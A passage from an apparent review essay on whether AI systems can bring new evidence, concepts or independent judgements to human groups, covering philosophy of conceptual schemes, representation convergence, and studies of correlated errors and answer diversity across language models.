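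Simulation extends the method to subjects where people can write down approximate rules. It can work out new consequences of a theory, such as how air would flow over a wing that nobody has built. Any mistake in the theory carries over into the results.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Developers can let a model attempt thousands of proofs and reward the ones that pass. This gives the model reliable feedback even on problems that no mathematician has solved, and AI systems have found new proofs that such checkers accept. The axioms determine which proofs pass, so this is also computation, but in mathematics people want to know what follows from the axioms.

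Most subjects have no such checker. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), a debate among management scholars and others, Felipe Csaszar argues that AI could learn business strategy if researchers built tests that gave a clear signal of success, as winning does in chess. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, doubts that anyone knows what the correct answers would look like for the most innovative decisions. She adds that training by feedback usually keeps a model fairly close to what it learned from text, because moving it far away makes its behaviour less stable.

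Instruments and experiments give a system a second source of information about the world, besides human records. If it takes a measurement Z, the data processing inequality limits what it can know about the world W to I(X, Z; W), the information in the records X and the measurement together. That can be much more than the records alone contain. A sensor in the unexplored cave, for example, would supply information that no paper contains. Beyond sensing, a system can also run experiments, as Ross King's robot scientist Adam did when it formed hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes and then grew yeast to test them.

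### When the credit belongs to the tool

The group could reply that it can run the same computation or buy the same instrument. Taken literally, this is true of everything an AI system does, because the system is itself a program that the group could run if it had a copy. It is more useful to split the marginal contribution into two parts:

- the tool's contribution = V(group with tool) − V(group)
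- the system's contribution = V(group with tool and system) − V(group with tool)

Some astronomers might be able to answer 50 out of 100 questions on their own, 70 with a new telescope, and 73 with an AI system operating the telescope. The telescope would then have added 20 answers and the AI system 3. If the system had pointed the telescope at objects the astronomers would have passed over, the total might have been 85 and the system's contribution 15.

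A system deserves credit mostly for choosing what to measure or compute and for interpreting the results. For example, it deserves credit for factoring a number if it invented the method, but if a group already knew a good method and lacked only a faster machine, the credit belongs to the machine.

The split can mislead when the tool and the system depend on each other. A robot arm is useless without software to guide it, so the arm would score zero and the software would get all the credit. Testing another group with the software but no arm would reveal this.

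### The powered-flight argument

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that models trained on the past can't break with it. Their main example is powered flight. In the late 1800s, the geologist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, agreed. The German gliding pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896. Nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, a machine built by the scientist Samuel Langley failed, and the *New York Times* predicted that a working flying machine would take one to ten million years.

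Wilbur Wright wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". Felin and Holweg call such a mismatch between belief and available evidence a *data-belief asymmetry* and regard it as essential to new knowledge. The belief led the brothers to work out why earlier machines had failed and to run experiments that produced the missing evidence. In Felin and Holweg's account, a language model treats as true whatever its training text asserts most often, so a model trained on everything written by 1633 would have described Galileo as deluded for claiming that the Earth goes round the Sun.

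This describes a model trained only to predict text. Rewarding a model for solving tasks whose answers can be checked can lead it to favour a rare correct answer over a common wrong one. But nobody in 1633 could have written a check for whether the Earth moves, so Galileo's case remains difficult.

Felin and Holweg acknowledge that they chose an example in which the unlikely belief proved right, and that it is hard to tell such beliefs from delusions in advance. Testing set the Wrights apart from the many inventors who were just as stubborn. In 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of up to 200 small model wings. Those measurements weren't in any library, so a model that had read every book would have lacked them, as Kelvin did. An AI system with a wind tunnel could have collected them. The story therefore supports letting AI systems run experiments more strongly than it supports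 the view that they can't discover anything.

Someone still had to think the wind tunnel was worth building. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that the Wrights belonged to a community in which most researchers followed the evidence while a few gambled, and that developers could train or instruct some models to gamble. That would easily produce contrary beliefs, but an instruction to disagree doesn't supply a theory of why gliders crash, and a contrarian model without such a theory has no particular experiment to propose.

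In the 2026 debate, Karim Lakhani points out that the Wrights built on thirty years of other people's research and failures. He argues that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, which AI can do on a far larger scale than people can. Felin answers that almost all possible combinations are worthless, and that recombination doesn't explain why anyone would try the right one. Csaszar's more damaging reply to Felin and Holweg is that people, too, learn only from past experience. If that ruled out new ideas, the Wrights could not have had theirs. Felin and Holweg therefore need to show that people have some ability that models lack. They propose causal reasoning, but experiments are needed to determine whether models lack it.

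As evidence, Felin cites Bonelli's 2025 study of venture capitalists. Those who adopted machine-learning tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes, and were less likely to back the unusual ventures that became rare, major successes. The study shows what happens when investors rely on software that predicts from past outcomes, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can test its own ideas.

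A more direct test is to train a model only on old text and see whether it can anticipate what came next. Felin discusses Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich whose training texts stop at dates between 1913 and 1946. He concludes that they can only restate the dominant beliefs of their time, but his essay reports no experiment testing this. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford have built a larger model called Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). Both are small by current standards, so a failure would be weak evidence of what a stronger model could do with the same books. A success would need careful checking, since a single misdated document could contain the answer.

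The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* mentions a harder version, suggested by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, in which a model trained only on text up to 1911 would try to derive general relativity. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, but physicists in 1911 could already read much of what it required. Bernhard Riemann had presented the geometry it uses in 1854, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way they couldn't explain with Newton's laws.

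## Whether machines could have concepts that people lack

A model that derived general relativity from the physics of 1911 would need new concepts as well as new beliefs. An astronomer of Newton's time could have understood the claim that Mercury's orbit drifts more than Newton's laws predict, though nobody yet had the measurements to support it. The same astronomer could not have understood the claim that gravity is the curvature of spacetime. Someone can add the first claim to a group's beliefs just by reporting it, but has to teach the group a new concept before it can understand the second.

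People can often build a new concept from old ones. A mathematician of the 1820s could have followed Galois's definition of a group of symmetries, because it needs only the idea of rearranging an equation's solutions, but nobody had seen a reason to single out that concept. The number of concepts that can be built this way is enormous. Five yes-or-no questions, such as whether something is heavy or alive, distinguish 2⁵ = 32 kinds of object, and there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to divide those kinds into ones that fall under a concept and ones that don't. Nearly all of these concepts are useless, but a machine that found a useful new one would have a concept that people lacked, even though they could define it in words they already had.

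Philosophers have mostly argued about a stronger claim, that some mind might have concepts that nobody could ever express in a human language.

### Davidson's argument from translation

A conceptual scheme is a system of categories that someone uses to make sense of experience. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that the idea of a scheme we could never translate makes no sense. He reasoned that two groups with different schemes must speak languages that nobody can translate into each other, but he questioned what would make an untranslatable activity a language at all.

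Davidson objected to a common answer, that a language organises the world, because organising requires separate things to arrange. Someone can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be bewildered if told to organise the closet itself and not the things in it. A language that sorts the same shoes and shirts as ours has a great deal in common with ours, so much of it will translate.

Another answer is that a language fits the evidence. Davidson pointed out that a theory which fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable". To show that we can't make sense of this combination, he used a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for theories of truth. For every sentence of the language it covers, the theory must yield a statement like this one:

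"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the German sentence. If Tarski's condition captures what we understand by truth, we can't make sense of the idea of a sentence that is true but that we could never translate.

Davidson accepted that translation can fail locally, as when one language has a word that another lacks, because we can understand the gap by translating the rest of the language. But he saw no clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs. If a friend looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl (both are two-masted sailing boats), the friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently. We interpret the friend by assuming that they are right about most things, and in Davidson's view no evidence can force us to choose one interpretation over the other.

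Suppose a network examines scans and predicts which patients a drug will help. It is almost always right, doctors are right only 60% of the time, and nobody can say what the network detects. Davidson's argument allows for such a machine, because the network's answers, "will help" and "won't help", are already in our language, and doctors can check them by giving the drug. But according to the argument, showing that the network has an alien concept, and not merely a reliable response to some pattern, would require interpreting it, and a successful interpretation would express the concept in our terms. That seems a good reason to be careful with the word "concept", but it gives doctors no reason to ignore the predictions.

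### Limits of human understanding

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with an argument that Edward (2009) examines in *Nagel on Conceivability*. People who permanently have the mental age of a nine-year-old can't understand some truths that other adults can. Nagel imagines minds as far above ours as ours are above theirs. Those minds might understand things we never could, and he finds it "crazily self-important" to suppose that the universe contains only what we can think about.

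Edward objects that this explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us, but doesn't address Davidson's reason for doubting them, which came from Tarski. He then gives an example to show how both Davidson and Nagel could be right. A child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board. The child has every concept in the explanation but can't follow it and never will. So perhaps people could state every truth in a human language, as Davidson held, and still be unable to understand some of them, as Nagel held.

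The scan network might be a case of this kind. If someone extracted its rule and found a formula with ten million terms, each about the brightness of one point in the scan, the formula would contain only familiar concepts but would be too long for anyone to keep in mind. An AI system can therefore reach conclusions that people can't follow, even if it has no concepts that they lack.

Other philosophers argue that biology puts some concepts permanently out of human reach. Colin McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't give it a grasp of that property. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) gives the example of dogs, which are closed to the properties of electrons. McGinn believes that people are closed to the property of the brain that explains consciousness. Jerry Fodor argued that human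 thought has limits, without naming a particular mystery beyond them. He reasoned that any mind needs some built-in structure to learn, and he found it hard to see how such a structure could fail to restrict what the mind can believe.

Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that people can't form every possible representation of the world. But he argues that this puts no part of the world out of reach, because different minds can represent the same thing in different ways. People can't locate a wall by its echo as bats do, but they can measure the same wall with a tape. He also accuses Fodor and McGinn of confusing what the mind can do unaided with what it can do with assistance. That objection matters a great deal for human groups with tools. For example, anyone who knows some algebra can calculate distances in a ten-dimensional space, even though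 nobody can picture one.

Fodor's reasoning also applies to machines, because a network has a built-in structure too. McGinn, in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, holds that every conscious creature has limits on what it can think. If AI systems have such limits as well, a group would gain most from a system whose limits are different from its own, even if that system could grasp less overall.

The scan network couldn't show that people can never grasp the pattern it detects. Even if doctors failed to describe it for twenty years, someone might do so later. Vlerick notes that there is no way to identify a question that people can never answer.

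### Far AIs and strange intelligence

In *Another Kind Of Diversity*, an essay in the website Edge's 2015 collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn welcomed the prospect of machines that people can't understand. He distinguished "Close AIs", which think more or less as people do, from "Far AIs", which don't. Ludwig Wittgenstein had said that if a lion could speak, we could not understand him. Kosslyn took this to mean that lions and people live so differently that they sort the world into different categories, and he thought the same could be true of Far AIs. He proposed placing some AIs on the Moon or in deep ocean trenches, where they would educate themselves without human contact and deal with problems such as fine dust or immense pressure.

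Kosslyn thought that watching Far AIs could help settle an old dispute about mathematics. Realists believe that mathematical concepts exist independently of people, while constructivists believe that people create them as needed. If Far AIs faced very different problems from people but still developed the same mathematical concepts, he argued, this would count against constructivism.

How strongly a match would support realism depends on how likely the match would be if constructivism were true. Suppose realism makes a match 90% likely. If the AI learned from human textbooks, constructivism might make a match 88% likely. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally probable should then give realism a probability of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.88), or 51%. If the AI learned alone in an ocean trench, constructivism might make a match only 20% likely, and the same calculation gives 82%. These figures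 are invented, but they show why language models, which learn from human mathematics, are poor subjects for Kosslyn's test.

Even with an isolated AI, a constructivist could reply that anything that handles separate objects has a use for counting. Davidson's point about interpretation also becomes a practical problem. Observers would recognise prime numbers in the AI's work because they already know about them, but might mistake unfamiliar mathematics for noise, so they would tend to overestimate how much the AI's mathematics agreed with their own.

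Existing systems don't fit neatly into either of Kosslyn's categories. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, and regard AI as the strangest people have yet encountered. They distinguish outward familiarity, in behaviour, from inward familiarity, in the processes behind it. A chatbot, for example, can sound like a person while working quite differently. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, so they reject ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence.

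A system with an unusual pattern of abilities can help a group even if its concepts are ordinary, because its unusual mistakes correlate only weakly with people's mistakes. A pocket calculator, for example, has very different abilities from a person, but it has no concept that its owner lacks.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel base their expectation largely on the origins of AI systems, which have different hardware from brains, no evolutionary history and goals that their makers impose. Vallverdú (2026), in *Alien Epistemologies*, gives similar reasons for calling them "epistemic others". Yet different origins can lead to similar results. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, but all of them have wings because they are subject to the same laws of aerodynamics. To learn whether networks arrive at human concepts, researchers have to look inside them.

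### Whether networks and people converge

A network represents each photograph or sentence as a long list of numbers. To compare two networks, researchers can take a photograph of a wolf and find the ten other photographs that each network places closest to it. If the two sets share nine photographs, the overlap is 90%. The researchers then average the overlap across many photographs.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when some learn from images and others from text. They suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. If the hypothesis is right, building a more capable system is a poor way to get an unusual perspective, because the most capable systems will have the most similar representations.

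According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis predicts that if brains also represent this shared reality, whatever makes models more alike, such as greater scale and competence, should also make them more like brains. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence already overwhelming, including for convergence with the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging towards.

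In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much the representations of different networks converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only in local neighbourhoods, that is, in which items they place close together. After a correction for the similarity that unrelated representations would show by chance, the overlap between neighbours still grew with model size, but the similarity between whole arrangements mostly did not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, traced this second result to a possible flaw in the correction. The comparison uses the highest similarity score between any layers of the two networks, and correcting this maximum can itself remove the growth. They regard global convergence as an open question.

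*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found loose convergence across the whole arrangement. More capable models increasingly agreed on which items are linked to which, much as two maps can show the same roads between towns but give different distances. The trend toward agreement weakened, both locally and globally, as the test required closer agreement on distances.

None of these measures can rule out an additional concept. Two doctors might group nearly all scans the same way even though one has learned to recognise a tumour that appears in one scan in a thousand. That difference would barely affect an average over all the scans.

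Image classifiers offer more direct evidence that networks use features people miss. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, while a classifier gives it a completely different label. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features that people can't see, whereas critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers don't understand what they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the 2019 result as an example of strange intelligence. In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs until a classifier mislabelled them, for instance calling a dog a cat, and then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with the wrong labels. The labels looked like mistakes to people, but the new classifier still identified unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance, so the invisible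 features must carry information about what the photographs show.

These features are new to people, but the classifier uses them to assign labels that people chose, such as "cat" and "dog". The features are therefore additional evidence for old concepts. They might lead to a new concept if someone worked out what they have in common and found another use for it.

### If people can learn the concept, and if they can't

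Suppose a system has a useful concept that the people working with it lack. They can get much of the concept's value whether or not they can learn it. If they can learn it, their difference from the system is temporary. If they can't, they can still use the system's results, but only those they can check by other means.

Once people learn a concept from a machine, they no longer lack it, but they still benefit from it. Mathematicians have used Galois's groups for almost two centuries. For example, a group of people might answer 60 out of 100 questions and have a system that finds one concept a year, each of which raises their score by 2 once they learn it. After five years they would score 70. If the system were then removed, they would still score 70, so its marginal contribution measured that day would be zero. A fairer comparison is with a similar group that never had the system, which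 might still score 60 or might have found some of the concepts itself. Removing the system also means the group would miss any concepts the system would have found later.

People also need time to learn new concepts. Researchers have taught some of AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters, but if a system found ten concepts a year, all of them teachable, and people could learn only four, people would fall further behind each year.

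If nobody can learn the concept, its value depends on how hard the results are to check. A computer can quickly confirm a factorisation or a proof, even if nobody can follow the reasoning behind it. Vlerick and Boudry distinguish possessing a true theory from grasping it intuitively. They argue that people might be able to produce the true theory of consciousness even if it never made sense to anyone. A group with such a theory could calculate with it and test its predictions.

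Doctors could check the scan network's predictions by following the patients. If it made 100 correct predictions in a row, they could be about 95% confident that its error rate was below 3%, because a network with a 3% error rate would get 100 cases right in a row only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). This holds only for similar patients and scans. A doctor who knew what the network detected could judge whether a new scanner would interfere with it. Without that knowledge, the hospital would have to repeat the check, and might not realise it needed to.

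Some advice is nearly impossible to check. If a system recommended a constitution based on a concept that nobody could learn, the country would need decades to see how well the constitution worked, and would never know how the alternatives would have done. The concept might be excellent, but the citizens could benefit from it only by trusting the system.

People can also use a concept before they fully understand it. Doctors used the name "Parkinson's disease" for decades before anyone traced the illness to the loss of cells in one part of the brain. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed coining new words for concepts that people and machines don't yet share. They added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. One such word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. Length and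 variety are human concepts, so people were teaching a word to a machine, which is easier than learning one from it. Still, a name for whatever the scan network detects would let doctors ask which patients have it, compare their histories and look for a cause.

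## How much language models differ from people and from one another

A hospital could learn a lot about the scan network by comparing its mistakes with the doctors' mistakes, patient by patient, even without knowing what the network detects. Researchers have studied language models similarly, by asking many models the same questions and comparing their answers. Most of this work compares models with one another. Some compares them with people working alone, and very little compares them with people who already use AI.

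### Making the same mistake

Two language models may agree on a correct answer simply because it is correct, so a shared wrong answer is better evidence that they are alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. If two models miss the same 20 questions and choose the same wrong option on 12 of them, their agreement rate is 60%.

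The answers came from two public leaderboards that rank models on multiple-choice questions. One is Stanford's HELM, and the other is run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Chance" here means choosing at random among the wrong options. HELM's questions have three wrong options, and most of Hugging Face's have nine.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement by chance | Average agreement |
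|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had neither in common.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. (Some of those applicants may just have been weak, in which case 20 careful recruiters would have turned them down too.)

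A simpler measure counts every question on which two models are both right or both wrong, but it makes accurate models look alike. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will match on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two that are right half the time will match on only 50%. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

(observed matches − matches expected by chance) / (1 − matches expected by chance)

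Models whose results are unrelated score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together score 1. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance, so if they match on 91%, they score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Two models that are each 50% accurate would match on 50% by chance, so they also score 0.5 if they match on 75%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect each model's confidence. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In 12 pairs of models, they also trained the stronger model on the weaker one's answers, and the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two differed more.

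### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet against one another. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test that focuses on popular misconceptions, and each offered one true and one false answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula for the effective number of forecasters, the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. A market of forty copies did no better than a market of five.

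Mixing models helped somewhat. Across four families of similar size (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM), the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that above 2.5.

Much of the similarity between copies comes from the stage of training that uses feedback about which answers are better. Begin and colleagues compared versions of a model called Tulu 3 from just before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. The larger version's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%, so its developers had a good reason to accept the higher correlation. Giving the ten Llama copies different roles, such as sceptic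 or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 but did not clearly improve the market's accuracy.

These models are small. Because each question has only two options, any two forecasters who are wrong must give the same wrong answer. No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether ten people would have done better on questions about popular misconceptions.

### How far apart answers lie

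Requests such as "write a metaphor about time" have no wrong answers to compare, so researchers compare the meanings of the responses instead. They use a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. With lists of only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

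Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two versions of the Qwen model both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

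Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison sets a very low bar, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They compared pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% above 0.8 among all pairs of answers to the same request, with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

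Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, so this result may not mean that models are less varied than people. The researchers ran a small pilot with online workers to find out, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

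*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with people in 13 languages. Answers from a single model had an average similarity of 0.857, against 0.657 for answers from different people. That compares one model with many people, but most pairs of different models were also more alike than pairs of people. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) found the same pattern on standard creativity tests.

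A group of people would also want to know whether models give answers that people wouldn't. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* plots human and model answers in two dimensions. The human answers are spread thinly over the same region in which the models' answers form dense clusters. This suggests that models mostly repeat what some person would have written, but points that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be far apart in the full space. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers.

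### Counting claims and valid answers

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted what models assert. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. A program split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. If p is the share of claims that fall in a group, the diversity score is

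exp(−Σ p ln p)

summed over all groups. Four equally common claims score 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and three others 10% each, the score is about 2.6, because the source mostly repeats itself.

Newer models scored higher than older ones in most model families, while larger models scored lower than smaller ones. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 2,621 per topic, but the top 40 Google results for the same topics averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. The gap is at least this large, because Wright and colleagues could not fully correct for their less complete sample of web pages. Letting models read web pages before answering raised their average from about 940 to about 1,600.

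These results don't contradict the finding that capable models make similar mistakes, because a model can cover a wider range of ideas than its predecessor while making mistakes more like those of competing models.

Human groups already have search engines, so this comparison is more relevant than most. But the score doesn't show how much a model's claims overlap with those on the web pages. A model could make fewer distinct claims than the pages and still include some that none of them contains. The score also doesn't measure whether claims are true, so a model that invented facts freely would score well.

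Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about particular countries with Wikipedia. For five of eight countries, the models reflected the English version significantly more than the local-language version. They did not reflect the local-language version significantly more for any country. A historian who reads the local sources can therefore add facts that these models tend to leave out.

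When a list of valid answers exists, researchers can count how many a model gives. Kirsten and colleagues, who had found models giving only Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, also asked ten models to write about well-known people in six professions. All 100 of Llama 4's articles on "a well-known physicist" were about Stephen Hawking. On average, ten answers from one model contained between 1.9 and 4 different names. Together, the models covered only 2% of Wikipedia's list of composers and 24% of its list of women philosophers.

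The models could produce many more names than they first gave. When a user kept asking "Can you suggest a different person?", ten answers contained 8.2 different names on average, up from 2.9. A group that thinks to ask again can therefore get much of this variety from the tools it has. Switching models can also add variety. When asked to prove Fermat's little theorem, a result in number theory, two Gemini models consistently used induction, while two GPT models tended to derive it from a more general theorem of Euler's.

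Kirsten and colleagues did not make these requests of people. A person asked ten times to name a physicist might well say Einstein every time, and nobody would name all 4,983 composers on Wikipedia's list.

### What the measures can detect

Of the four things a newcomer might bring to a group, these measures mainly detect beliefs.

| Measure | Beliefs | Evidence | Aims | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
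| agreement when both are wrong | yes | indirectly | no | no |
| matches adjusted for accuracy | yes | indirectly | no | no |
| distance between texts | partly | no | no | rarely |
| distinct claims | yes | partly | no | rarely |
| distinct valid answers | yes | no | no | sometimes |

Two sources may make different mistakes because they have seen different evidence, but a list of mistakes doesn't reveal the cause. Counts of claims come closer to showing differences in evidence, since they rose when models could read web pages. Researchers can detect a concept by counting valid answers if they sort the answers by method. Kirsten and colleagues did this with proofs, and gave a new label to any approach missing from the list of known ones. Few studies examine concepts directly. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), by Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and Jennifer Hu, does so and concludes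 that alignment reduces language models' conceptual diversity.

The researchers chose every question, so none of these measures can detect a system's aims, such as a preference for investigating something else.

### Agreement compared with what?

Sources can agree because they think alike, or because some questions are easy and others are hard. Suppose two sources answer 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. Each answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

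| Questions | Each source's accuracy | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|
| easy | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% |
| hard | 30% | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% |
| all | 60% | 70% |

An analyst who knows only that both sources are 60% accurate will expect their answers to match on 52% of questions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but they match on 70%. Error consistency and error correlation are both 0.375. By the formula for the effective number, ten such sources would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones, even though they are unconnected. The correlation is zero within the easy questions and within the hard ones. The 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured between model families is barely higher than the 0.375 that difficulty alone produces here.

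Counting identical wrong answers doesn't avoid the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and anyone who misses it has an 80% chance of choosing one of them and a 10% chance of choosing each of the others. Two unrelated sources that both miss it will choose the same wrong option 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), which is more often than the average pair on HELM does.

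*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from exam design, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models went from agreeing far more often than expected to agreeing slightly less often than expected. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the correlated-errors study.)

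That could mean that the models were largely independent all along. Jo and colleagues raise another possibility, that the method estimates how hard a question is from the same models it is used to evaluate. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, the excess agreement looked like random noise. It reappeared as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

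Jo and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet tell which explanation is right for HELM. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some monoculture, a state in which many sources share the same errors. They advise researchers to decide in advance what kinds of agreement they regard as normal, then check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices.

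A group deciding whether to consult a second source can partly avoid the dispute over baselines. In the example above, the second source is right 37.5% of the time when the first is wrong, so it could offer a correction that often whichever baseline an analyst prefers. The baseline matters more when the group considers replacing the second source with another of the same accuracy. A replacement would help a lot if the original two fail together because of a blind spot it doesn't share, but much less if the questions are just hard.

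If every model fails a question that most people can answer, that suggests the models share a blind spot, not that the question is hard in general. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such cases in word puzzles. People found the words "loll" and "illicit" more than 80% of the time, while the models missed them 98% of the time. The models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with people, although the study measured the two kinds of agreement differently.

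### Models that resemble one another can still differ from people

Ten models that always give the same answers add no more than one of them would, but that one may add a lot to a group of people whose mistakes differ from its own. Suppose a group of people misses 40 questions out of 100. Ten identical models that get 20 of those 40 right could add more to the group than ten varied models that together get only 5 right. Studies of similarity among models are therefore weak evidence of what a model can add to a human group.

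Shi and colleagues compared language models with committees of three people on questions about AI safety. The errors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60 with each other, but each model's errors correlated at only about 0.41 with the committees'. Always choosing the better of the two models' answers would have scored three or four points lower than always choosing the better of people's answers and either model's. On these questions, at least, people and models differed more than the two models differed from each other. The 0.41 can't be compared with the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between model families, because the two studies used different questions, which may have varied more or less in difficulty.

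*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found an even sharper contrast across 19 types of question, with people tending to do worst where models did best (rank correlation −0.64). People were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on mathematics and reasoning. Some of this contrast may come from how the questions were selected, because the question writers set out to make models fail, and people and models answered different sets of questions. Questions that models fail are also useful for finding out what people can add to models, but testing what a model can add to people requires questions that people fail.

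People who already use AI may differ less from models than unaided people do. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons for each. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts and usually filled in most of them.

| Committees | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| with suggestions from Sonnet | rose by 7.3 points | fell from 36.7% to 20.6% |
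| with parts filled in by Gemini | rose by 11.5 points | fell from 36.2% to 21.8% |

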